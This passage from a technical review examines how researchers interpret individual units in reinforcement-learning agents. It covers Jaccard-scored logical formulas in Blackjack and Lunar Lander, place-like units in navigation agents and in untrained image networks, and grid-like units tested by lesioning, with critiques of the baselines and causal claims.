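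The researchers sample 10,000 states and count a unit as on wherever its activation exceeds 0. They leave out units that are on in 5 percent of the states or fewer. Each unit is now a string of 10,000 ones and zeros, and so is each concept. The Jaccard score measures their agreement as overlap divided by union:

J = (number of states where the unit is on and the concept is true) / (number of states where the unit is on, the concept is true, or both)

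It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

The procedure uses beam search to look for the best formula for a unit. It first joins atomic concepts in pairs with AND or OR, or negates them with NOT. It then scores every result, keeps the best ten, and builds longer formulas from those, up to five terms. Dropping all but ten candidates in each round makes the search fast, but can also make it miss the best formula.

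Neuron 28 in the Blackjack network matches player totals from 17 to 21 with J = 0.92, meaning that of all the states in which the neuron is on or the total is in that range, both are true in 92 percent. Its output weights are 0.371 for stick (take no more cards) and 0.157 for hit (take another), so when it is on, it raises the estimate for sticking more than for hitting. Neuron 13 matches totals from 6 to 10 (J = 0.79). Its weights are −0.811 for stick and −0.352 for hit, so it lowers the estimate for sticking more than for hitting. Neuron 17 matches a dealer's card from 7 to 10 (J = 0.89). In Lunar Lander, neuron 19 matches ground contact by either leg.

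Some of the cutoffs in these formulas may come from the search method. The search allows at most five terms, but "ten or less" would take seven, one for each total from 4, the lowest possible, to 10. If neuron 13 were on for every total up to 10, the search would have to omit two. Omitting 4 and 5, the rarest, would reduce the match least and produce the formula the search found. A plot of the neuron's activation against the player's total would show whether it is also on for 4 and 5.

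Neuron 5 in Lunar Lander has a more tangled formula, with x for horizontal position (the pad is at 0), v for horizontal velocity and θ for the craft's angle:

[x not in (−0.25 to 0) AND θ not in (−1 to −0.15) AND (v in (−0.4 to 0.2) OR x in (0.25 to 0.4))] OR θ in (0.15 to 1)

In the researchers' example, the lander is to the right of the pad, at x = 0.27, and the unit is strongly active. The formula excludes only a strip just to the left of the pad, so it does not describe a "right of the pad" neuron. To the left of x = −0.25, the first condition is true again, and a lander drifting slowly there also satisfies the formula.

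### What a high Jaccard score is worth

Suppose that a unit is on in a fraction q of states, that a formula is true in a fraction p, and that the two have nothing to do with each other. Their expected overlap is pq, and the score comes to

J = pq / (p + q − pq)

If p and q are both 0.1, this is 0.05. If both are 0.9, it is 0.81/0.99, or 0.82. A unit that is nearly always on can therefore score 0.82 by coincidence, while the same score can be an impressive match for a unit that is rarely on.

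The search makes this worse because it can pick formulas that are always true. "Usable ace or no usable ace" holds in every Blackjack state, so its score is q, the fraction of states in which the unit is active. The formula has only two terms, so the search tries it in the first round, and no unit can end up with a score below its own q. A unit that switched on at random in 89 percent of states would score at least 0.89.

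Neuron 6 has exactly that score, with the formula "not 9 and not 10 and not 11". The rules of Blackjack give a rough baseline for it. If each card is equally likely to be any of the 13 ranks, 21 of the 169 ordered two-card deals total 9, 10 or 11, so the formula is true of 88 percent of opening hands. The share over whole games should be slightly higher, since hands of three or more cards have these totals less often. The same kind of count gives a baseline for the other units.

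| Unit | Formula | Reported J | Share of opening hands where the formula is true | J for an unrelated unit of equal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 35% | 0.21 |
| Neuron 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 15% | 0.08 |
| Neuron 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Neuron 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 88% | 0.78 |

A unit that was always on would have a J equal to the share in the fourth column. For neuron 28 that share is 0.35, far below the 0.92 that Jiang and colleagues report, so this unit does track high totals. For neuron 6 the share is 0.88, so the reported score of 0.89 is barely higher than an always-on unit would get.

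Two very different units could have produced neuron 6's score of J = 0.89. One is on for every hand that fits the formula and for 87 percent of the hands that don't, so it barely distinguishes 9, 10 and 11 from the other hands. The other is off for every hand that doesn't fit the formula and for 11 percent of the hands that do, which would make it a fairly good detector. The ordinary correlation coefficient, which is zero for unrelated patterns regardless of how often each occurs, is 0.34 for the first unit and 0.71 for the second.

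Jaccard is still a reasonable choice for comparing formulas for the same unit. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, it passed both checks that accuracy failed. On units whose meaning they knew in advance, it ranked right descriptions above wrong ones with a score of 0.81 out of 1, while correlation reached 0.88. They suggest that correlation does better because turning activations into on and off discards information. They also insist on scoring a description with data not used to find it. Jiang and colleagues used the same states to find their formulas and to score them. That matters little in Blackjack, which has only a few hundred distinct states, but it could inflate the score of a five-term formula in Lunar Lander.

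The frequency problem was milder in Mu and Andreas's original work. In their image network, they counted a channel as on only at the 0.5 percent of image positions where it was most active, so an always-true formula would have scored 0.005. In their sentence network, they set the threshold at 0, as Jiang and colleagues later did, and the problem appears. They present four dense-layer units as examples. The highest-scoring unit, at 0.586, has a formula that amounts to "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second does not contain *sleeping*, *alone* or *nobody*", and they labelled it "unclear". The other three have recognizable rules, such as a high overlap in wording, and scored between 0.118 and 0.239.

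Untrained networks provide a baseline for this kind of search. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ran a similar search on channels of image networks, separately for five ranges of activation. In trained networks, the lowest range had the best average score, 0.27, against 0.09 for the highest, but its formulas were mostly broad ones like "black or blue or grey". In untrained networks, every range got formulas of this kind, and they concluded that these are the search's default answers when activations are random. Jiang and colleagues tested a second Lunar Lander agent, with continuous controls and a different training algorithm. They found formulas similar to those in the first and took this as a sign that the method is robust. They had no untrained agent for comparison, so some of the similarity could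 come from the search and its list of concepts.

The choice of score can reverse a comparison between a trained and an untrained network. Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode a floor plan from the memory of sighted agents. The untrained agent's memory scored higher on intersection over union, at 42.9 percent against 40.1 percent for the trained agent's. The trained agent's memory scored higher, at 61.8 percent against 53.1 percent, when they averaged the accuracies for free and blocked space so that the more common kind would not dominate the score.

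### Changing the hand or changing the unit

Jiang and colleagues tested their formulas by taking a state that fits a unit's formula, changing it so that it no longer fits, and checking both the unit and the agent's action. In blackjack, lowering the player's total from 20 to 14 against a dealer's 9 changes neuron 28's activation from 2.044 to −1.030, and the agent hits instead of sticking. Raising the total from 6 to 17 switches neuron 13 off, and the agent sticks instead of hitting. In Lunar Lander, moving the craft from x = 0.27 to x = −0.24 changes neuron 5's activation from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent fires its main engine instead of the left one.

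These results are evidence about tuning, since they confirm for a few states that the unit turns off as its formula predicts. They do not show whether neuron 5 comes back on farther to the left, because the tested value, x = −0.24, is just inside the excluded strip. They are also not evidence that the unit caused the change of action, because the whole network receives the new state. The move from 6 to 17 should switch neuron 13 off and, according to its formula, neuron 28 on, and both changes favour sticking. Any competent Blackjack player sticks on 20 and hits on 14 against a 9, so an agent without neuron 28 would pass the same test if it played well.

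Clamping a unit would change its activation while leaving the cards the same. Since these units feed the output directly, part of the effect can be calculated from the published weights. At an activation of 2.044, neuron 28 adds 2.044 × 0.371 = 0.76 to the estimate for sticking and 2.044 × 0.157 = 0.32 to the estimate for hitting, a net difference of 0.44 in favour of sticking. That is large in a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. But 63 other units also contribute, so one unit's weights aren't enough to tell whether it changes the choice between sticking and hitting.

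To find out, an experimenter would hold neuron 28 at 2.044 when the player has 14 to see whether the agent sticks, then hold it at 0 when the player has 20 to see whether the agent hits. The push is the same size whatever the cards, so it will change the choice only when the agent's estimates for hitting and sticking are close. A single reversal would therefore mean little, and the experimenter would need to measure the share of hands in which the choice changes and compare it with the share for other units held at their own typical values. Other units can also push the choice. Neuron 13, for example, has a net push of 0.94 towards hitting at the activation it has when the player's total is 6.

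Even a successful clamp would not show whether neuron 28 tracks a high total or the decision to stick, because the two nearly always occur together. The agent does stick on some low totals, such as 15 against a dealer's 5. If the neuron is off in those hands, it tracks the total, and if it is on, it tracks the decision. Checking this only requires reading the activation.

*Escaping Local Views* (2026) reports clamping results for concept slots in a policy that controls a team of units in the combat game StarCraft. The designers built each slot to hold one concept, so the results don't carry over to ordinary neurons. One slot was high while a particular enemy was near and dropped sharply when that enemy died. The unmodified policy won every game, but it won only one game in ten with this slot fixed at 0 and two in ten with it fixed at 1. One would expect harm at both values if the policy depends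 on changes in the slot's value. With another slot, the policy won six games in ten at 0 and nine in ten at 1, a difference that could easily be chance.

A more demanding test replaces a unit with a rule that is meant to describe it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) did this for a network that learned to predict legal Othello moves from recorded games, without any reward. The researchers fitted decision trees that predict dense-layer units from the state of the game. The network kept its essential behaviour when they replaced the units with the trees' outputs, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the same units or held them at their average. For neuron 28, the equivalent would be a rule that outputs the unit's typical active value for totals from 17 to 21 and 0 otherwise. If the agent made nearly all the same decisions with the rule in place, but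 many different ones with the unit silenced, the rule would describe what the agent uses the unit for.

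## Place-like tuning in trained agents and in untrained networks

In a navigation task, researchers can compare a unit's activation with the agent's position, which the simulator stores at every step. Several teams have found units in trained agents that are active mainly in one part of an arena, like place cells in a rat. But similar units also appear in networks never trained to navigate, including some with random weights.

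### Mapping units in a simulated water maze

The Morris water maze is a standard navigation test in which a mouse swims in a cloudy pool until it finds a hidden platform. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-dimensional version, a square arena 300 units wide with an invisible platform in the south-east corner. The agent has 12 lines of sight within a view of about 57 degrees, and each returns the colour and distance of the wall it meets. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the platform within 200 steps. In the version they studied most, the only landmark is a small poster on the north wall. The agent's network includes a recurrent layer.

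Liu and Borisyuk mapped the first dense layer after the recurrent one, on the branch that leads to the policy. Each layer has only 16 units. They chose this layer because its maps were the most visually compelling, so its units may not be typical of the network.

To map a unit, they ran the agent from 216 starting positions and laid a 30 × 30 grid over the arena. The value at grid point i is

a_i = (1/N) Σ_j z_j · exp(−d_ij / 20)

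where z_j is the unit's activation at step j, d_ij is the distance between the grid point and the agent at that step, and N is the total number of steps. A step taken exactly at the grid point has a weight of 1, and a step taken 20 units away has a weight of 0.37. They then subtracted the map's average, which leaves positive values where the unit is more active than usual and negative values where it is less active.

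As printed, the formula divides by the number of steps rather than the sum of the weights, so the map also depends on where the agent spends its time. The map of a unit with a constant activation of 1 would trace the agent's paths, with high values wherever it often goes. Liu and Borisyuk note that the maps depend on the agents' routes, and that some maps from agents that circle the arena show the circle.

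The spatial score condenses a map into one number. With m_i for the map's value at point i after subtracting the average,

S₊ = Σ m_i · m_j · exp(−d_ij / 50), over all pairs of points where the map is positive

S = (S₊ + S₋) / Σ m_i²

where S₋ is the same sum over the points where the map is negative. Neighbouring grid points, about 10 units apart, get a weight of 0.82, while points 150 units apart get 0.05. The score is therefore high when the positive values lie together in one area and the negative values in another. It does not require the area to be small. A large area contains more close pairs, so a unit that is more active across a whole half of the arena will outscore one with a small, sharp field. A high score means that the map is orderly, which is a weaker finding than that the unit resembles a place cell.

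Directional tuning was measured by drawing an arrow for each heading, with a length proportional to the unit's activity at that heading, and averaging the arrows. The average arrow is long if the activity is concentrated around one heading.

The spatial and direction scores both developed within about the first 1 million of the 3 million training steps and changed little afterwards. To relate the scores to behaviour, Liu and Borisyuk trained an image classifier to sort the agents' routes into five strategies, such as going directly to the platform, trying a corner first, or circling. Late in training, agents with higher spatial scores took the direct route more often, and the correlation was stronger for direction scores. The platform is always in the south-east corner, so heading may be more useful to an agent than position.

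These are correlations across agents that also differed in how they were trained. Some received supervised training on an extra task, such as identifying which quadrant of the arena they were in. The quadrant task gave the highest spatial scores of the classification tasks, and such tasks generally improved final performance too. An extra task could therefore have raised both spatial scores and performance without one causing the other.

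Two further results suggest that higher spatial scores do not always come with better performance. Most extra tasks with a numerical answer, such as the distance to the platform, had no significant effect on performance, though as a group they raised spatial scores slightly. Liu and Borisyuk also gave agents two tasks at once, naming their quadrant and the wall they faced. These agents matched the best single-task agents on both place and direction scores, but their lead in performance was not statistically significant (p = 0.12 and 0.21).

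### Maps that settle before the skill does

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, used a similar arena with a corridor along the top and the target at its far end. A pink wall blocks a shortcut into the corridor. The wall is missing in a fraction p of episodes, which opens the shortcut and also removes the arena's main landmark. This time they mapped 64 units in the recurrent layer. They divided by the sum of the weights, so that a unit with constant activation has a flat map, and rescaled each map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

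Their measure of tuning, the mean local variance, is the standard deviation of the values inside a 5 × 5 window, averaged over every possible window. Low values mean the map changes gradually. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 scores 1.00, while a map with +1 in the left half and −1 in the right half scores 0.14, because only the windows across the boundary contain any variation. Like the spatial score, this measure favours orderly maps of any shape.

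The local variance fell sharply early in training and then levelled off. Over the same early period, the agents learned to reach the target quickly when the shortcut was closed, which is easier because there is only one way in. Their use of the open shortcut kept improving long afterwards. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that spatially consistent activations are necessary for basic navigation but insufficient for advanced strategies. The results support the claim that they are insufficient, since agents with settled maps still missed the shortcut. They don't establish that the activations are necessary, because much else in the networks changed during the same early period. Testing that would require disrupting the maps, and Liu and Borisyuk leave ablation to future work.

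They also sorted the maps from all agents into 12 clusters, which came in opposite pairs. For each group of units that were more active in some area, another group of about the same size was less active there. Later layers can use either kind, but place-cell criteria look for peaks of activity, so they would probably miss many units of the second kind. A cluster centred on the target's corner was the most common at first and then declined, while one that covered the long way into the corridor became more common.

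A map can also hide information because it averages over all visits to a place. A unit that depends on both place and route may look like a noisy place unit. Below the corridor, the agent passes through many of the same places whether it is heading for the shortcut or for the long way round. The combined activity of the 64 units differed between the two cases, and the difference grew with training. Agents on different routes also see different things, but the difference still grew when Liu and Borisyuk gave every network the same views by replaying one agent's recorded actions through all of them.

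### How far the architecture decides

In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025), the agent's memory is a hand-built chain of units modelled on a region of the hippocampus. The agent moves through a maze of 19 × 19 tiles with a first-person view and looks for an invisible reward. Its network reduces each image to 16 features, and a high threshold keeps them at zero about 97.5 percent of the time. Each feature feeds its own chain of 71 units:

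x_{t+1} = S·x_t + J·u_t

Here x holds the activations along the chain and u is the feature. S shifts every activation one place down the chain at each step, and J adds the feature to the first eight places. Training never changes these connections.

The chain works as a delay line. Suppose one feature responds to the sight of a certain corner. The 30th unit in its chain is then active between 23 and 30 steps after the agent sees that corner. If the agent always takes the same route from there, it will be on the same stretch of floor each time the unit is active, and the unit will have a place field. If its route varies, the field will spread out. Lin and colleagues found that fields were broader farther along the chains, as this predicts. Units active about 16 steps after the input carried the most information about position, and later ones carried less.

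For comparison, they replaced the chains with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent layer whose connections are all trainable. Its units' maps had no localized fields, yet this agent averaged a 93 percent success rate, compared with 86 percent for the agent with chains, so an agent can evidently solve this maze without units that look like place cells.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because its LSTM agent received the features without the threshold. A feature that is active 2.5 percent of the time is likely to be active in only a few places, so some of the localization may come from the sparse input. Performance depended on the combination of architecture and input. The LSTM's success rate was 56 percent with sparse input, and the chains' success rate was 71 percent with dense input. Maps from those two agents would help separate the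 two effects.

LSTM units can have place fields under other conditions. *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes LSTM units with well-isolated fields that together covered a maze. The fields formed in a pre-training stage and remained after the network had learned a rewarded task. However, the units also became active outside their fields when the agent paused at a junction. The recurrent networks in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) learned to work out their own location, and their hidden units had stable place fields. These units had little or no tuning to head direction, though all of them received it as input.

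An architecture can make place fields almost unavoidable, as a delay line does for an agent with fixed habits. Whether a trainable recurrent layer develops them depends on what it is trained to do. The water-maze agents support this, since a task that required them to output their location strengthened spatial tuning without any change to the architecture.

### Place-like units in networks that never navigated

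Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, asked whether such units require any training in navigation. They built a virtual laboratory measuring about 6 by 11 units and marked out a square area 2 units wide inside it. From each of 289 grid points in the square, they took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart, for a total of 6,936 views.

They fed these views to two convolutional image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and to a vision transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about how images are laid out. They tested two versions of each network, one trained to recognize objects in photographs and one with random weights. None of the networks had a memory, chose actions or received a reward.

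They classified every unit by criteria from neuroscience:

- For place units, they counted the fields in the unit's map, accepting fields that covered between 10 pixels and half of the area.
- For head-direction units, they averaged arrows for the 24 directions, as Liu and Borisyuk did.
- For border units, they compared the average activation near each wall with the average in the middle, and accepted scores above 0.5.

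Many units in both early and late layers passed, and most responded to a mixture of variables, often place and direction. In a convolutional layer, each unit is one position in one channel. The same part of the picture shows different parts of the room as the viewer turns, so a unit's position in the convolutional map doesn't by itself give it a field in the room.

Random weights can produce place fields because the view changes gradually as the viewer moves, and so does the weighted sum a unit computes from it. If the unit is active only when that sum exceeds zero, it will be active over connected regions of the floor. Among many thousands of units, some will have a region of the right size and shape to count as a place field.

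Luo and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the viewer's location, heading and distance to the nearest wall. Even when trained on only 30 percent of the locations (about 87), the probes did much better on the rest than guessing at random or always guessing the centre. This held for all three architectures, both trained and untrained, although the untrained VGG-16 was less accurate than the trained one. Guessing the centre is an easy baseline to beat because it misses by roughly 40 percent of the area's width on average.

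To test whether the place-like units supplied the location information, the researchers ranked units by spatial score, excluded a growing share from the top, and trained new probes on the rest. Accuracy barely changed, even when they excluded a large proportion, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the original probes reduced accuracy more, but new probes could still read the location after most of those units were gone. Location information was spread across the networks, and the place-like units were no more important to it than others. Layers with more place-like units also didn't clearly contain more spatial information.

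*Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* argues that input connections that learn to carry information about place cannot easily explain much of what rodent place cells do.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and an editorial assessment that called the findings important but the evidence incomplete. The reviewers mostly objected to the paper's conclusions about brains. One pointed out that place cells and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, which a network that only processes images cannot explain. Another asked about grid cells, which the paper doesn't test for.

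Some of the reviewers' objections also apply to artificial networks. The first reviewer suspected that the room was special, because its walls had distinctive features that simple visual filters could use to identify a location. The third reviewer found the tuning much weaker than in the brain and the criteria for place units looser than usual. This reviewer also noted that only a small minority of place units lacked direction tuning, so many of the others might be responding to a particular view. These objections limit how many convincing place units one should expect in an untrained network, but the units still need to be counted, because an agent that navigates by sight could have units of this kind.

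Luo and colleagues trained only the linear probes on spatial errors and left the image networks' weights fixed, so this training cannot have produced the place-like units. The second reviewer objected that the training had turned the image networks into navigation networks. Luo and colleagues replied that linear probes are standard practice in neuroscience and that the untrained networks gave similar results.

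The third reviewer's main complaint was that Luo and colleagues had described a null hypothesis, that spatial tuning is a by-product of processing images, without testing whether real data exceed what it predicts. To show that brains have nothing more than such by-products, the reviewer argued, they would have to compare the number and quality of tuned cells in brains and networks. In their response, Luo and colleagues largely accept this reading, calling the work a cautionary tale and the networks null models, not models of the brain. They planned to blur the images to match a rodent's eyesight, vary the room, and check how the units' fields change when the surroundings do. The published version is still unrevised.

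### What an agent's place map needs

Luo and colleagues' result leaves open whether place-like units are useful to a trained agent. They withheld units and trained a new probe on the rest, so the probe could find the same information elsewhere. A trained policy has fixed weights, so it can't relearn where to find that information. They call the exclusion of units "lesioning" in a short conference version of the paper, but they never silenced units in a working agent. The third reviewer said the way to justify the claim would be to have the network navigate and then lesion its tuned units.

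The two tests can give very different results in the toy agent described earlier. A new probe trained without h1 and h2 can still decode the goal perfectly from the unused copy, h3. Under the exclusion test, h1 and h2 would therefore count as superfluous, even though they control the agent's behaviour.

Studies of agents also need an untrained baseline. Liu and Borisyuk's first water-maze checkpoint, taken after roughly zero training steps, is close to one. But untrained agents barely move from where they start, so their spatial maps differ from those of trained agents because of their paths as well as their weights. Replaying one agent's actions through both the trained and untrained networks, as Liu and Borisyuk did to study routes, would remove the difference in paths.

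A baseline can show that training changed the tuning, but only an intervention can show that the agent uses it. Lin and colleagues tried one on the 128 units of a dense layer between the agent's memory and its actions. They ranked the units by spatial information,

I = Σ_i p_i · λ_i · log₂(λ_i / λ)

where p_i is the share of time the agent spends in area i, λ_i is the unit's average activation there and λ is its overall average. They then shuffled the output weights of 32 units at a time. With the 32 least informative units, the agent still reached the goal every time, in 1,065 frames on average. With the 32 most informative, its success rate fell by 4.9 percent and the average journey grew to 2,794 frames.

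The experiment shows that the agent depends on these 32 units as a group, but it is weaker evidence for Lin and colleagues' conclusion that spatial information is causal to the agent's performance, because the measure of spatial information also rises with the strength of a unit's activation. If the agent spends equal time everywhere, a unit with an activation of 1 in a tenth of the maze and 0 elsewhere has 0.33 bits, while a unit with an activation of 3 in the same places has 1.00, although the two maps have the same shape. The top 32 may therefore include many of the most active units, and the bottom 32 many nearly silent ones, whose output weights hardly matter. A fairer comparison would shuffle the weights of 32 units that are just as active on average as the top 32 but have flatter maps. If the agent's journeys then stayed short, the damage from shuffling the top 32 would be much better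 evidence that the agent relies on place tuning.

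## Grid-like and position units in agents that navigate by self-motion

An animal walking in the dark can track its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. Small errors in speed and heading also add up, so the estimate drifts unless something corrects it. Networks trained to do the same often contain units that resemble the brain's grid cells, and several teams have silenced or replaced such units to test whether navigation depends on them.

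### What a grid code is good for

A network that path-integrates has to update its code for position, g(x), after every step Δx:

g(x) → g(x + Δx)

In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of grid cell theories, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) compare how easily a network can update its estimate of position from self-motion with different codes. With place cells, the active cell and the step together determine which cell should be active next, but covering a large area takes a great many cells. Cells with several irregularly placed fields can distinguish more positions, because each position has its own combination of active cells, but the network needs a separate update rule for each combination.

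Grid cells come in groups called modules, in which all cells have the same triangular lattice of fields, shifted by different amounts. A step north from any of a cell's fields therefore always passes the activity to the same neighbouring cell. One module cannot distinguish positions a full lattice period apart, but several modules with different periods can together.

Subtracting one position's code from another's gives the distance between them. Suppose one module repeats every 3 steps along a line and another every 4. Position 2 then has the code (2, 2), its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4, and position 7 has the code (1, 3). Subtracting the first code from the second, wrapping around where necessary, gives (2, 1). The only number from 0 to 11 with these remainders is 5, so position 7 is 5 steps ahead of position 2. An agent that stored its goal's code could subtract its current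 code to find the way there, even over ground it had never crossed. Neuroscientists call this vector-based navigation.

In a grid-like code, a single unit's activity indicates only that the agent is at one of the points on a lattice. Identifying which point requires combining activity across modules.

### Measuring gridness

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) first trained a network to path-integrate, without any reward. Its input was the speed and turning rate of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. A recurrent layer of 128 units fed a dense layer of 512 linear units, which fed the outputs. The training targets were the activations of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells, computed from the rat's true position and heading. Dropout silenced a random half of the linear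 units at every training step. Because dropout acts on individual units, it favours some ways of dividing information among them over others. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of the rat's position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

The gridness score measures how closely a unit's map resembles a triangular lattice. It starts from the map's autocorrelogram, which gives the match between the map and a copy of itself for every possible shift. A triangular lattice produces a central peak with six others around it, 60 degrees apart. Banino and colleagues cut out a ring around the centre, rotated it, and correlated it with the unrotated ring. If r_θ is the correlation after a rotation of θ degrees, then

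gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

They repeated this for rings of several sizes and kept the highest value. A square lattice matches itself when rotated 90 degrees, so r₉₀ is 1 and the score cannot exceed 0.

Banino and colleagues classed 129 of the network's 512 linear units, or 25 percent, as grid-like, where chance would give about 26. A unit qualified if its grid score passed a threshold. They set the threshold by moving the fields in each unit's map to random positions and taking the score that 5 percent of these shuffled maps exceeded, which averaged 0.37. Another 10 percent of units resembled head-direction cells and 9 percent resembled border cells. When they retrained the network 100 times, the share of grid-like units averaged 23 percent. They also scored units from 500 untrained networks, which gave a lower threshold than the shuffled maps did, so random weights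 alone do not explain the count.

However, units can pass the threshold without being good grids. Dorrell and Whittington call these units "somewhat griddy" and cite concerns that they are no more grid-like than smoothed noise. Smoothed noise might pass a shuffling test because its blobs can be fairly evenly spaced, and moving them to random positions destroys that spacing.

### Replacing the goal code

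Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent, this time with 256 linear units, of which 21.4 percent were grid-like. A second recurrent layer, the policy layer, chooses the actions and learns from reward. It receives the current activations of the linear units (the current grid code) and a stored copy of their activations from the last time the agent reached the goal (the goal grid code). Despite their names, both codes include all 256 units, not just the grid-like ones.

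The grid network and the policy layer learned separately. The grid network kept learning from its place and head-direction targets, and reward affected only how the policy used the grid-like units. Those units are therefore a product of supervised training.

In the main task, the agent searches a square arena for an unmarked goal, earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal, and restarts from a random spot until the episode ends. The agent averaged 289 points, or about 29 arrivals per episode. An agent that received simulated place cells instead scored 238. In more complex mazes, Banino and colleagues also gave the policy the grid network's outputs, its predicted place and head-direction activations, instead of the linear units. This agent did much worse, even though the network computes those outputs from the linear units. The policy evidently benefits from how the information is encoded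 as well as from the information itself.

In the most direct test, Banino and colleagues waited until an agent had reached the goal six times, then replaced its goal code with the code from a random place it had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, though the goal was not there. The result of this resampling suggests that the agent uses the code to tell where the goal is. But the experiment was a single run that replaced all 256 units together, so it is evidence about the code as a whole, not about the grid-like units in particular.

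### Silencing the grid-like units

To isolate the grid-like units, Banino and colleagues silenced part of the goal code and left the current code intact. The standard agent was unsuitable for this test because its policy had always received either a complete goal code or, before the agent first reached the goal, none. Setting a quarter of the code's units to zero might have made the agent fail regardless of what those units represented. They therefore trained a new agent, silencing a new random 20 percent of the units in its goal code every 100 training steps.

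They then silenced 64 of the 256 units at a time: those with the highest gridness, a random set (excluding strongly directional units), and a set whose maps had several patches of activity but no grid. The last group is the kind of control that Lin and colleagues' shuffling experiment lacked. The table gives average scores, including those of two agents trained differently.

| Agent | Goal code during the test | Score |
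|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Complete | 289 |
| Agent trained without a goal code | None | 123.2 |
| Agent trained with gaps | Complete | Not reported |
| Agent trained with gaps | 64 random units silenced | 152.5 |
| Agent trained with gaps | 64 patchy non-grid units silenced | 151.7 |
| Agent trained with gaps | 64 most grid-like units silenced | 126.1 |

Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the score by about 26 points more than silencing either of the other groups. This gap was 0.38 of the standard deviation between episodes. Banino and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42 for this effect size, but that is too narrow for 100 episodes per condition. The formula they print gives a standard error of 0.14 and a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.66. The extra damage is probably real in this agent, but its size is uncertain.

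They attribute the mild effect to the training. A policy trained with some units silenced learns to work out the goal's location from the remaining ones, whereas an animal with a brain lesion has had no such training. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't apply equally to all three groups. Silencing 25 percent of the units at random closely resembles what the agent met in training, but a random mask would almost never silence nearly every grid-like unit at once. The training may therefore have protected the agent better against the random lesion than against the targeted one, which would widen the gap between their effects.

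The table doesn't give the agent's score without a lesion, so it's unclear how much more the grid-like units mattered than the randomly chosen ones. If the agent scored 289, as the standard agent did, the random lesion lowered its score by 137 points and the grid lesion by 163, and the two groups of units mattered almost equally. If it scored only 160, the drops were 8 and 34 points, and the grid-like units mattered about four times as much.

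The patchy control group isn't fully matched either. Banino and colleagues drew its 64 units from a pool of 174, leaving 110 similar units in place. If this agent had about as many grid-like units as the standard one, roughly 55, the targeted lesion removed all of them. If similar units can compensate for one another, removing a whole class does more damage than removing a third of a larger one. A fairer test would silence 20 grid-like units in one condition and the same fraction of the patchy units in another.

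### Does the task produce the grid, or the training target?

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) dispute that grid-like units appear in path-integrating networks because the task itself calls for them. They trained more than 5,500 networks to path-integrate, staying close to settings that had produced grids before but varying the architecture, the training settings and the form in which the network had to report its position. Most of the networks located themselves to within 10 cm, but few had grid units, even though a single such unit was enough for a network to be counted as having them. The threshold for a grid unit was high, at a gridness of 0.8 in their main comparison.

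The deciding factor was the form of the target. No grids emerged when the networks had to output coordinates, or the activations of place cells with an ordinary bell-shaped (Gaussian) field. They emerged only with targets that had a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and then only sometimes. A common way to build such a target is to subtract a wide Gaussian from a narrow one:

f(d) = α_E · exp(−d² / 2σ_E²) − α_I · exp(−d² / 2σ_I²)

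where d is the distance from the centre of the field, the α's are strengths and the σ's are widths. The reason lies in the frequencies that the target contains. A single Gaussian is made up mostly of very slow variations across space, and its strongest frequency is zero. Subtracting the wide Gaussian removes the slow variations and leaves a peak at

k*² = 2 / (σ_I² − σ_E²) · ln(α_I σ_I³ / α_E σ_E³)

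in one dimension. Hidden units that have to reproduce such targets through a linear readout do best by varying at that frequency, and so they become periodic. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre and half as strong, the period comes to about 6.5 times σ_E.

The period therefore depends on a width that the programmer chose, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the period rose steadily with σ_E. Their networks also formed only one module each, whereas an animal has several. They also found that the code behind several earlier papers used a variant of the formula that the papers didn't mention, and that grids depended on this variant. When they gave the targets several fields of varying widths, as real place cells have, the networks path-integrated about as well as before but had no grid units.

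Sorscher and colleagues, whose networks were among those criticised, published a reply, and the critics answered it twice. Dorrell and Whittington say one disputed point was how finely the settings have to be tuned. They don't think this objection is fatal, because the brain could use the right settings. The two sides share much of their theory. The analysis that links periodic units to the target's frequencies builds on Sorscher and colleagues' work, which already implies that plain Gaussian targets should fail. They still disagree about whether the successful targets are realistic. The critics have the better case on this point, because recorded place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than one with an inhibitory surround.

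Path integration itself affects the grid pattern. When researchers optimise a code for such targets without path integration, the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which animals don't show. Adding path integration aligns them. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells follow from path integration together with an accurate code for position and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. On this account, the grid is evidence of several pressures combined, some of which the modeller supplies.

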